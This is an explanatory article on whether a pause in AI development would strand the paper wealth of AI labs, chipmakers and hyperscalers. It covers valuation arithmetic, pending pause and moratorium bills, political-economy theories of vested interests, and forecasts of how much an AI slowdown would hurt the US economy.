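# AI company valuations and the cost of a pause: would restraint strand paper wealth?

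## How share prices reflect expected growth, and what a pause could strand

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence or supply the chips and computing power for it owe part of their market value to profits that investors expect years from now. A pause on AI development would delay or rule out some of those profits. It could wipe out a good deal of *paper wealth*, the market value of shares and other holdings that their owners have not sold, which gives people who stand to lose that wealth a reason to oppose a pause. Economists call something a *stranded asset* when it loses much of its value early because rules, technology or demand change. They took up the term mainly in debates about coal, oil and gas under climate policy. People disagree about whether it fits AI, and whether the prospect of such losses makes restraint harder to adopt.

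Three groups of companies matter most here. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Nvidia designs most of the chips the labs use. The hyperscalers, mainly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, run very large data centers, partly for their own products and partly to rent out.

### From expected profit to share price

A share is a claim on a slice of whatever the company will earn for its owners, this year and in every later year. To put a price on that claim, analysts use a discounted cash flow calculation, which adds up expected future cash and counts later cash for less:

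V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here V is the company's value today, C₁ is the cash that investors expect in one year, C₂ is the cash they expect in two years, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return they demand for waiting and for bearing risk. At a rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now.

A hypothetical company will earn 10 billion dollars next year. Investors expect its profits to grow by 30% a year until year ten and by 4% a year after that, and they demand a return of 10%. On these assumptions, the company is worth about 924 billion dollars, or 92 times next year's profit, and more than three quarters of that value comes from profits expected after year ten. If profits grew by only 4% a year from the start, the company would be worth about 167 billion. The difference of roughly 758 billion is its *growth value*, the part of its price that depends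 on profits growing faster than 4% a year.

Now suppose a new law holds the company's profits flat for one year, after which the old path resumes. The company's value drops by about 8%. If the law instead convinces investors that fast growth will never return, the value drops by 82%. Next year's profit is 10 billion dollars in every case, and no factory has closed. The paper loss therefore depends heavily on whether investors believe the pause will end. Other changes can also lower share prices. A rise in the discount rate from 10% to 11% would cut the same company's value by 18% without any news about AI.

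Real share prices move this way all the time. Nvidia's market value reached a record of about 5.7 trillion dollars in early October 2026, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the close on October 30 it had fallen by about 770 billion dollars, to 4.93 trillion. *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that figure and linked Nvidia's loss of the top spot to investors' concerns about AI spending. On December 4, Nvidia and other AI shares fell on news unrelated to a pause. Nvidia fell steeply again after a report that it would probably delay a quarterly filing, and the others fell on a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets (*Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, The Straits Times, 2026).

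A huge market value does not show how much of a company's share price depends on further growth, which has to be calculated separately for each company. When Nvidia's shares stood at their October record, its valuation was near a multi-year low, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). A valuation can fall while the share price rises if expected profits rise faster.

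### Paper wealth, cash and machines

Anthropic's initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the general public) shows how far paper wealth can exceed the cash raised. In the offering, priced on November 18, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at 83 dollars each. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that this price valued the whole company at 1.5 trillion dollars. The sale raised about 81 billion dollars, a little over 5% of that value. The other 95% or so came from applying the same price to all the shares that were not sold that day.

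According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the shares began trading the next morning at 111.50 dollars, briefly reached 114.99, which valued the company at more than 2 trillion dollars, and fell to around 95 by mid-afternoon. The fall from the peak erased roughly 360 billion dollars of paper wealth, although Anthropic's staff, computers and bank balance stayed the same.

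A rise in the value of a company's stock can also produce a loss on paper. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) traced an 80 billion dollar "loss" in Anthropic's accounts to the rising value of its own stock, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. The company's cash flow over the first half of the year was positive, at 3.9 billion dollars.

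Owners cannot all turn paper wealth into cash at the quoted price, because a rush to sell would push the price down. Paper wealth is still useful, because a high share price lets a company raise money cheaply, pay staff partly in shares and borrow on better terms. Anthropic could raise 81 billion dollars by selling a twentieth of the company only because buyers valued the rest so highly. A lasting fall in the price would not affect the machines a company already has, but it would make new ones harder to pay for.

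Values change weekly, so each figure in the table below is dated. By November 20 Nvidia had fallen behind Alphabet to become the world's fourth most valuable company, according to Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026), a Reuters story in Arabic. Anthropic's shares dipped below their offer price in late November, then recovered to 98.85 dollars in early trading on November 30, a Reuters price cited in Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). OpenAI has no market price yet, and its offering is now likely to come in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, went public in June.

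| Company | Measure | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Record market value | about 5.7 trillion dollars | early October 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Nvidia | Market value at close | 4.93 trillion dollars | October 30, 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Alphabet | Market value | above Nvidia's | November 20, 2026 | Al Bayan |
| Anthropic | Value at the offer price | 1.5 trillion dollars | November 18, 2026 | Krudy |
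| Anthropic | Value at 98.85 dollars a share | about 1.8 trillion dollars (scaled up from the offer price) | November 30, 2026 | Parekh |
| Anthropic | Cash raised in its offering | 81.3 billion dollars | November 2026 | CBS News |
| SpaceX | Cash raised in its offering | 75 billion dollars | June 2026 | CBS News |
| OpenAI | Share offering | expected in 2027 | as of October 28, 2026 | Parekh |

### Four things that restraint could strand

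**Equipment** means chips, servers, the buildings that house them and their power supply. Chips and data centers account for most of AI's capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets. How much of this equipment a given rule would strand depends on whether it has another use. The same chips can often do both *training*, which builds a model, and *inference*, which runs a finished model for users. A company that had to stop training could switch many of its machines to inference, though a large increase in inference capacity might lower what each machine earns.

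IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, a sceptical commentary prepared with the help of an AI research tool, argued that AI chips make poor collateral because a new design can quickly make an old fleet uncompetitive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees, saying that customers can transfer the chips among themselves and that software updates extend their working life. If the commentary is right, a pause would strand less value than the chips' purchase price suggests, because much of that value would have gone within a few years anyway. A pause might even slow the loss if it also slowed the arrival of better chips.

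**Unsold inventory** is goods that manufacturers have built or begun to build but not yet delivered. Nvidia and server makers such as Dell and Super Micro would bear this loss, which can't exceed the value of the goods already made or in production.

**Debts and purchase commitments** oblige companies to pay later regardless of demand. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, showed that the company must pay for very large amounts of computing power while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total than Mowshowitz, who put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $131 billion the company had on hand before its share offering.

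Suppliers count on the money that AI labs have committed to spend. Microsoft made 24.1 billion dollars in sales to OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. If restraint cut a lab's revenue, either the lab would pay for computers it did not need or its supplier would lose expected income, depending on the contract terms. Lenders are also exposed. In the second half of 2026, six financial firms, including BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Apollo, announced a plan to raise 500 billion dollars to lend to Nvidia's customers. The plan so far rests on memorandums of understanding, so the sum is a target that has yet to be lent. A shareholder whose stock halves in price is poorer but owes nothing, whereas a borrower that cannot make its payments defaults and passes the loss to its lender.

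**Growth value** has no physical form, so nobody can repossess it or sell it for scrap. It can disappear within hours and return just as fast if expectations recover. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost about 2.3 trillion dollars in one session.

### Three forms of restraint

"Pause" covers several proposals in American politics that would fall on different assets.

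A *training pause* halts or strictly limits the development of more capable models while existing ones stay in use. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would impose one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Later that month, Semafor still described it as a bill Sanders planned to introduce. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, outlines two measures that investors would have to price separately. The first is a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set safety rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, investors would have to guess where it falls between the one-year delay and the permanent stop in the invented example above. The second is a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning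 systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments.

Such a law would mostly reduce the part of a lab's valuation that rests on expected growth. Inference could continue, which would preserve today's sales and much of the use of today's chips. But the permanent ban would remove whatever value depends on superhuman systems, even if the pause were short. For Anthropic that part may be considerable, since Mowshowitz read its prospectus as a plan to have AI systems build better AI systems, with a warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed. The ban could also threaten current revenue, because it covers the deployment of systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and a regulator might find those abilities in a model already on sale.

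A *wait between model generations* is much milder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one on November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Under the proposal, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model in research on its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Separately, it has delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

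This wait restricts how a lab uses a new model internally. It would not in itself stop the lab from selling access to that model, and the lab could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime. Its equipment, stock and debts would therefore be almost unaffected. A single 90-day delay to all future profits would cost the invented company about 2% of its value. A wait that recurs with every generation would cost more, because it lowers the rate of growth instead of delaying profits once.

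A *data center moratorium* stops the approval or construction of new data centers of any kind. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would impose one on AI data centers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first of its kind. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reported that the sponsors presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for federal rules. A draft from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 open letter that asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months,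 but the bill would still let labs train new models in the data centers they already have.

The first losses from a pause that halted data center construction would be physical. Half-finished sites would earn nothing while interest accrued on their construction loans, Nvidia and the server makers would be left with equipment that had nowhere to be installed, and labs that had reserved space in future data centers would not get it. Owners of finished data centers might gain, since customers would have to compete for a fixed supply. A hyperscaler with plenty of working capacity could lose part of its growth value but charge higher rents, while Nvidia, which depends on new orders, would have no such income to offset its losses.

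## The view that paper wealth makes AI restraint politically costly

In September 2026, a reader wrote to Slow Boring, a newsletter on politics and economics, in favor of an international agreement to slow AI down. The reader doubted that politicians would accept one, because a slowdown might burst the AI bubble and sink the economy, and asked, "Will political incentives just force us to keep racing and hope for the best?" Yglesias (2026), who writes the newsletter, printed the question in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* and rejects the economics behind it. Some older theories, however, suggest that the reader had a point about the politics.

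On this view, a pause would remove some of the future profits built into AI share prices. Prices would fall as soon as investors expected a pause, perhaps months before any law took effect, and shareholders would see their losses the same day. Everyone else would benefit from a lower chance of disaster, but they couldn't identify a disaster that the pause had prevented. Shareholders would therefore fight a pause early and hard, while few others would campaign for it, and a politician who expected this might well decide not to propose one.

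### Why a few losers can outweigh many winners

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest don't necessarily act on it. In a large group, one member's contribution almost never decides the outcome, and each member enjoys the result whether or not they contributed. A self-interested person therefore doesn't contribute, even if everyone in the group agrees on the goal. Large groups overcome this only by compelling people to join or by offering something that outsiders can't have, as the American Medical Association did with its journals and its help in malpractice cases. Small groups can often act without doing either, which is why an industry with a few firms sometimes wins a tariff at the expense of millions of consumers.

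Invented figures show how lopsided the result can be. Suppose a pause would cost Nvidia's shareholders 1 trillion dollars and be worth 10 trillion to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, or about 29,000 dollars each. Suppose also that a 100-million-dollar lobbying campaign can move the odds of a pause by one percentage point in either direction. That shift is worth 10 billion dollars to Nvidia's shareholders, a hundred times what the campaign costs. It is worth 100 billion to the public, but only about 290 dollars to each person, too little for any one person to fund a campaign alone. A rival campaign would need only about thirty cents from each person, but on Olson's reasoning hardly anyone would contribute.

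The owners of paper wealth are not a small group, though. Millions of people hold Nvidia shares through pension and index funds, and a saver with 3,000 dollars in the company has little reason to lobby, much like a voter with a vague fear of AI. But the company can lobby on shareholders' behalf, because it already exists for non-political reasons and its managers can spend its money without asking each shareholder to contribute. Olson described the lobbies of large economic groups as by-products of organizations that people support for other reasons, which fits a listed company fairly well. A very large firm with an interest all its own is a "group of one" and is in an even better position to lobby.

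The basic idea is older than Olson's book. Giberson (2010) traced it to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of the Smoot-Hawley tariff. Schattschneider thought the interests for and against the tariff were about equal in theory, yet nearly all the pressure on Congress came from its supporters.

Olson argued that particular industries have outsized power over questions that mainly concern themselves, but that business as a whole is a large, poorly organized group with no such advantage on broad national questions. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as 5.5 million dollars a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed. A rule about data center permits looks like a question an industry would win. A proposal to halt AI development might become a national argument about jobs and survival, where a few companies' head start in organizing would matter less. Others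 doubt that dispersed groups are as weak as Olson thought. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) discusses one challenge to his view, Gunnar Trumbull's book on the political power of "weak interests."

### Punishment that nobody organizes

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in his 1982 essay "The Market as Prison," reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's *The Political Economy*, that companies can make a policy politically damaging without lobbying. A government can order its officials to do their jobs, but in a market economy it can't order companies to invest, so it has to make investment worthwhile. A reform that lowers expected profits therefore lowers investment, workers lose their jobs, and voters punish the officials in power. Executives don't have to intend any of this, because cutting back when prospects worsen is ordinary prudence. They may cut back as soon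 as somebody suggests the reform.

Lindblom was writing about unemployment as the penalty, and he mentions stockholders only briefly. Share prices strengthen the argument mainly because they move quickly. Job losses from a canceled data center take months to appear in the statistics, whereas AI shares could drop within minutes of a credible report that Congress would pass a pause. Legislators would see that part of the penalty before they voted. A lasting fall in share prices would also make new data centers harder to finance.

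Officials may avoid a policy because they fear the damage it would do, even if that damage would never occur. Yglesias suspects that something like this explains why the Trump administration presented itself as the AI industry's greatest friend. Data center construction made up a large share of recent economic growth, and the administration seems to have concluded that growth would collapse without it.

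A training pause does not entirely fit Lindblom's account because its purpose is to make companies invest less in training, whereas lawmakers who pass a pollution rule want the factory to keep running and see any lost investment as an unwelcome side effect. Lawmakers who passed a pause could hardly promise that nobody would lose by it, and would have to defend at least some of the losses as necessary for safety.

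Lindblom conceded that business does not always win: "Change is repressed, not wholly stopped." Executives exaggerate the harm that rules cause them, and governments often sweeten a reform with tax breaks or loan guarantees. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* reports that business groups there varied a good deal in how well they blocked tax increases. The post distinguishes instrumental power, which comes from political activity such as lobbying, from structural power, which comes from officials' fear that investment will fall.

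Structural power also depends on how easily a company can leave. Good Authority, a political science site, describes research in which Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke used this point to explain why the American bank bailout was less generous than the British one. An AI lab facing a purely American pause could threaten to train its models abroad, though export limits on advanced chips, like those in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, would weaken the threat. Under an international agreement with few holdouts, the lab would have very few countries to move to.

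### Owners on both sides

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) develops these ideas into a theory of climate politics as a contest between two groups of asset owners. One group owns assets that worsen climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and climate policy threatens their value. The other owns assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. The theory assumes that more valuable assets bring more political power, partly because their owners can pay for lobbying and partly because officials are reluctant to damage a valuable industry.

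On that assumption, a political victory for either side helps that side win the next one. If oil companies block a climate law, their assets keep their value and the companies remain strong opponents of the next law. If the law passes, their assets lose value and the companies become weaker opponents.

Colgan and colleagues borrow a scheme from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Clean air rules impose costs on a few and benefit many, so they usually need someone, such as a campaign group, to organize the people who would gain. A pause on AI seems similar, but it could also protect workers from a loss that is personal and easy to picture. Colgan and colleagues count labor as an asset too, so a programmer who expects AI to make their skills worthless is in much the same position as the owner of a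 house on an eroding coast. If enough workers fear that loss, supporters of a pause would be defending more than an invisible benefit.

The risk of human extinction is harder to fit into this view. It threatens every asset, including Nvidia shares, so no group of owners has a special stake in preventing it. Share prices are also a poor guide to how worried people are. Yglesias remarks that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. They expect AI to advance quickly, and for an investor that expectation outweighs the fear that it will end badly.

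Colgan and colleagues describe an "existential politics" that begins when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance. Few AI investors would face such a loss under a training pause that left existing models in use. A lab whose plans depend on ever more capable models would be closer to it than Microsoft, which would still have its software and cloud businesses.

Owners also sometimes support rules that cost them money. A company may support a rule that hurts its rivals more, or back a mild rule to prevent a worse one. Colgan and colleagues interpret Exxon's support for a nominal carbon tax in the second way. Amodei opposes a pause but has proposed a short wait between model generations. His proposal could be an attempt to prevent a stricter rule, but it is equally consistent with a sincere belief that a wait is the better policy.

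E-IR's *Asset Revaluation and Beyond* finds the theory inspiring but limited. Jessica Green, one of the theory's three originators, has since developed it in a book. According to the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, Green argues that owners of green assets are still fewer and politically weaker than owners of fossil assets, and proposes using tax, finance and trade institutions to create more owners of green assets.

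### Does delay make restraint dearer?

If asset values bring political power, delaying restraint looks dangerous. Each funding round or share offering at a higher price adds owners who would lose money if restraint came later, so resistance keeps growing. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of 83 dollars would lose money if a pause cut the price to 60, while an early investor who paid a small fraction of the offer price would still be far ahead.

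This ratchet argument conflates the amount at stake with the number of people who hold it. A larger amount should strengthen resistance, if Colgan and colleagues are right about where power comes from, even if no shares change hands. More owners might weaken it. Olson's reasoning implies that a founder with a tenth of a company will fight harder for its share price than a million savers who share the same tenth. The savers do have votes, and officials might try to protect their retirement accounts without being asked, but the argument would then need evidence that politicians fear these new owners.

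Another objection is that later buyers know about the risk and pay less because of it. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 billion dollars if no pause happens and 400 billion if one does. Leaving aside any extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, a fair price today is

P = (1 − p) × 1,000 + p × 400

where p is the probability of a pause. The table compares buyers who think a pause unlikely with buyers who take it seriously.

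| Billions of dollars | p = 10% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price today | 940 | 760 |
| Loss if the pause passes | 540 | 360 |
| Gain if the pause fails | 60 | 240 |
| Difference between the two outcomes | 600 | 600 |

The objection is partly right, because the worried buyers lose less when the pause arrives. They also have a weaker claim to sympathy or compensation, because the discount paid them for taking the risk. But once they own the shares, defeating the pause is worth 600 billion dollars to them, the same as to buyers who never considered a pause. The discount weakens their resistance only if people fight harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. If a dollar lost counts for twice as much as a dollar gained, the worried buyers' stake is about 16% smaller, which leaves most of the incentive in place.

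Selling AI shares does not remove the incentive to oppose a pause, because the buyer takes it on. Colgan and colleagues make the same point about selling a coal mine, which changes who has the vested interest without removing it. Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, started selling 1% to 2% of his AI shares a week because he was worried about the prospect of a political debate over a pause. The buyers of his shares probably worry less about a pause than he does, or they would have wanted a lower price.

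The weaker part of the ratchet is its assumption that a higher share price always means more to lose, because the loss depends on the gap between a company's value with a pause and without one. Suppose the company above doubles in value to 2,000 billion dollars because its existing products sell well, and would now be worth 1,400 billion under a pause. Its owners would still lose 600 billion, but that is 30% of the company's value instead of 60%. Delay makes restraint more costly if prices rise on hopes for future models, but may not if they rise on sales of existing ones.

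Governments can also pay the losers. Colgan and colleagues note that the British Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. Compensation at market value would become more expensive as valuations rose. It could also encourage owners to refuse an offer if they expect a better one later.

In May 2026, McCluskey estimated how a pause would affect his investments and how much political opposition it would meet. He modeled a two-year international pause and expected American shares to fall by more than a quarter, but thought the damage would create only "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken the pause. He also expected significant pressure for a strong pause from voters worried about their jobs, along with military considerations that he found hard to predict. He declined to say which would prevail. His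 forecast is milder than the Slow Boring reader's fear that politicians would never slow down at all. Pressure to weaken a pause could lead to exemptions or an early restart even if the law stayed on the books.

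## The view that the economy could absorb an AI slowdown

A crash in AI shares would not necessarily cause a slump, although the Slow Boring reader assumed it would. In the autumn of 2026, several economists argued that the United States could lose a good deal of AI investment without one. If they are right, officials have less reason to fear a pause.

### Workers and capital have other uses

Yglesias points out that the resources now going to AI would not otherwise sit idle. Fears about a slowdown often rest on what he calls "partial equilibrium thinking," in which people change one thing and hold the rest of the economy fixed. For example, Fortune (2025) carried an estimate that data center spending was adding about one percentage point to American growth, and a reader might conclude that growth would be a point lower without it. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment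 in equipment would be negative*, reported a similar calculation for business equipment.

If AI construction slowed, electricians who wire data centers could wire hospitals instead. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to describe how such a shift could happen. The AI boom began when the US was already near full employment and inflation was above target, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates. Higher rates held back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. If the boom ended, rates could fall and some of that investment could recover. Capital is also scarce. An August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, linked the scale of AI borrowing to rising government bond yields.

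The subtraction also overlooks imports. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 billion on a data center and $70 billion of that buys foreign hardware, investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $70 billion, and GDP rises by only $30 billion. Furman found that the whole buildout had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly for this reason. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) shows the same offset in the official figures. If investment and imports have similar knock-on effects, the end of the construction boom would have little net effect on GDP.

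Interest rate cuts take months to produce new houses, and workers may have to move or retrain. Yglesias's objection is therefore more convincing about output two years after a pause than about unemployment in the following quarter, and a politician close to an election may care more about the short term. If a slowdown causes a recession, EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends the usual remedies of lower interest rates and government aid to struggling families. Persistent inflation could make the Federal Reserve slower to cut rates.

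### Companies that might gain

Some large owners of AI assets could gain from a slowdown. Amodei called for one in September, and other AI leaders backed him. Afterwards, Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Gil Luria, head of technology research at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, expected a slowdown to hurt companies that sell infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. The sellers include Nvidia and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. In Luria's view, the hyperscalers could stop building and "just digest what they have." Their revenue could keep rising while their capital expenditure fell, leaving them with more cash. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses and its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it already had.

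Halting data center expansion would leave a hyperscaler with more cash, but would not necessarily raise its share price. A hypothetical hyperscaler brings in $200 billion a year and spends $180 billion of it on data centers, leaving $20 billion. If it spent only the $90 billion needed to replace worn-out equipment, it would keep $110 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 billion a year forever is worth $1.1 trillion today. If it instead kept building for five years, with $20 billion left over each year, its shares would be worth more than if it stopped only if investors expected more than about $165 billion a year from the sixth year on. Shareholders who expected less would gain from a halt. On September 14, shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta did rise, while chipmakers' shares fell.

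Even if stopping would pay, the hyperscalers keep building because each fears losing customers to the others. *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. According to the paper's calculations, this contest leads technology companies to build about 50% more capacity than would be efficient. A rule that bound all of them could let each one cut spending that it is afraid to cut alone. Luria also called slowing down an all-or-nothing game, and doubted that the labs were serious about it because none had announced a moratorium on training.

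Dan Ives, another technology analyst whom Roytburg cites, instead saw Meta and other developers as the winners if only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, because the slowdown could give them time to catch up. They would not have that advantage if a pause covered every lab.

Luria's prediction depends on revenue holding up, and some of the hyperscalers' revenue comes from the AI labs. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language article *AI崩盘终极推演* (2026), the investment research firm TS Lombard argued in October that much of the industry's income comes from technology companies buying from one another. Even so, Microsoft and Meta have less reason than Nvidia to fight a pause to the end, so the industry might not lobby together.

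### Why the American economy is less exposed than its stock market

In several analyses published in November 2026, the research consultancy Capital Economics expected an AI retreat to slow American growth without severe damage. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* reported that the firm's chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated a pullback would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points. His colleague Stephen Brown thought a recession unlikely as long as businesses and households still wanted AI services. Developers would then have reason to finish the data centers they had started, and the long construction times would make the decline gradual. Two other factors would also limit the damage: much of the hardware is imported, and technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. Shearing added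 that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom, and that bank borrowing was more central to the housing crisis of the 2000s.

Vicky Redwood, also of Capital Economics, expected AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall by about 10% in 2028, a fall she thought might take 0.1% off GDP (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She expected economies that make the hardware to suffer more, with growth in 2027 around 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea. An American politician could ignore most of that loss, but the negotiators of an international pause could not, because they would need both governments to help control the supply of chips.

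These forecasts concern a commercial slowdown, and a legal halt could be much harsher. If the damage grew in proportion to the cut, a complete stop to AI investment would cost about 1% of GDP, ten times Redwood's figure for 2028. Brown's point that long construction times would soften a slowdown would not apply to a data center moratorium that stopped construction work, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would. Brown also lists restrictions on data center development among the risks to investment. A training pause is closer to the slowdown Capital Economics considered, since developers could keep building data centers for customers who use existing models.

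### A loss to shareholders and a loss to society

Shareholders lose when a company's expected profits fall, but the loss to society can be very different, because a good part of the company's profit may be money that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. Society loses when people go without something they would have valued, or when workers and machines stand idle.

Suppose a pause stops a chipmaker from selling a million chips at $40,000 each. The chips would have cost $10,000 each to make, so the chipmaker's owners lose $30 billion. Each chip would have earned its buyer $40,000, but $25,000 of that would have come from business taken from rivals and only $15,000 from new services that people want.

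| Who is affected | Gain or loss, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The chipmaker's owners | −30 |
| Companies that would have bought the chips | 0 |
| Rivals that keep their customers | +25 |
| Society as a whole, if workers and materials find equally good uses | −5 |
| Society as a whole, if they stand idle | −15 |

Company valuations can also understate what society would lose from a pause. A company rarely captures the full benefit of what it sells, so a pause that delayed a medical discovery might harm patients far more than shareholders. In *AI now a key driver of growth*, published in July, Capital Economics expects most of the productivity gains to come later, as businesses take up the technology. Redwood puts these gains at about 1% a year for several years. A training pause would leave some of them intact, because many businesses have yet to make full use of existing models. Society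 would have to weigh whatever it did lose against the lower risk of disaster, which doesn't appear in company accounts.

When applied to the politics of a pause, this distinction weakens Lindblom's argument more than Olson's. In Lindblom's account, officials hold back because they fear unemployment, and they have less to fear if displaced workers soon find other jobs. In Olson's account, lobbyists respond to their own losses, so the chipmaker in the example would fight just as hard over its 30 billion dollars even if the loss to society were zero.

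### Household spending, credit and builders in debt

Falling share prices can hurt people who own no shares through what economists call the wealth effect: shareholders who feel poorer spend less, and their spending is other people's income. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, explain that when portfolios gain value, households feel richer over the long run, can borrow more easily and have less need for precautionary savings. Shares make up nearly 40% of household wealth in the United States, compared with 15% in France. By their estimate, growing wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% rise in American consumption in 2025.

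Econbrowser gives the estimate as 2.7 cents of spending for each dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a 3 trillion dollar fall in share values would reduce yearly spending by 81 billion dollars, about a quarter of one percent of an economy of roughly 32 trillion. According to Econbrowser, a loss on that scale probably would not make GDP shrink, though a disorderly market could depress demand further by creating widespread uncertainty.

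The wealth effect also helps explain an apparent conflict in Capital Economics' figures. In July the firm attributed about a third of the past year's American growth to AI, far more than the 0.3 points it later said a pullback would subtract from growth. Redwood estimated that the stock market rally had lifted GDP by a further 0.4%, and the two together come to about a third of a growth rate slightly above 2%. The more reassuring 0.3-point estimate omits the wealth effect, which makes up more than half of the combined exposure.

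Estimated economic losses are much higher for larger crashes. The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, reprinted from The Economist, argues that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cause a recession by reducing household spending, an effect that would dwarf the loss of AI investment. Bloomberg Economics modeled a smaller fall in shares combined with a pause in data center construction, which makes its scenario the closest to a moratorium. 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大* (2026), a Chinese account of the exercise, reports the modelers' warning that the results are rough. The estimates in the table are not strictly comparable because some measure growth and others measure the level of GDP.

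| Estimate | Assumed shock | Effect in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood, in Ma | AI investment slows, then falls 10%; S&P 500 share index ends 2027 17% below its October peak | 0.3 points off growth, then 0.1% off GDP; about 0.4% more from lower share wealth |
| Furman | AI building boom and share gains both disappear | GDP about 0.6% lower, unemployment about 0.3 points higher |
| Bloomberg Economics | S&P 500 falls 20%, data center construction pauses, credit tightens | Growth 1.5 points lower, two quarters of contraction |
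| The Nightly | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com bust | Household spending down by 1.6% of GDP, recession |
| TS Lombard | S&P 500 falls 30%, technology shares 40% | GDP about 2% lower, 800,000 construction-related jobs lost, mild recession |

The forecasters disagree mainly about how far share prices would fall and how lenders would react. The more optimistic economists have a good case that the economy could absorb a slowdown in construction, but a pause severe enough to halve AI share prices could cause a recession even if every laid-off electrician found work.

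Losses can also spread through credit. When shares and chips fall in value, they are worth less as collateral, and companies that borrowed against them find it harder to borrow again. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, warned in December that heavy borrowing and complex financing could amplify a market fall in this way, according to 第一财经's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (2026). In October the International Monetary Fund described a bust scenario, not a forecast, that cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reported the scenario alongside the counterargument that the largest cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash. Bloomberg Economics and TS Lombard expected more defaults but no repeat of the 2008 banking collapse.

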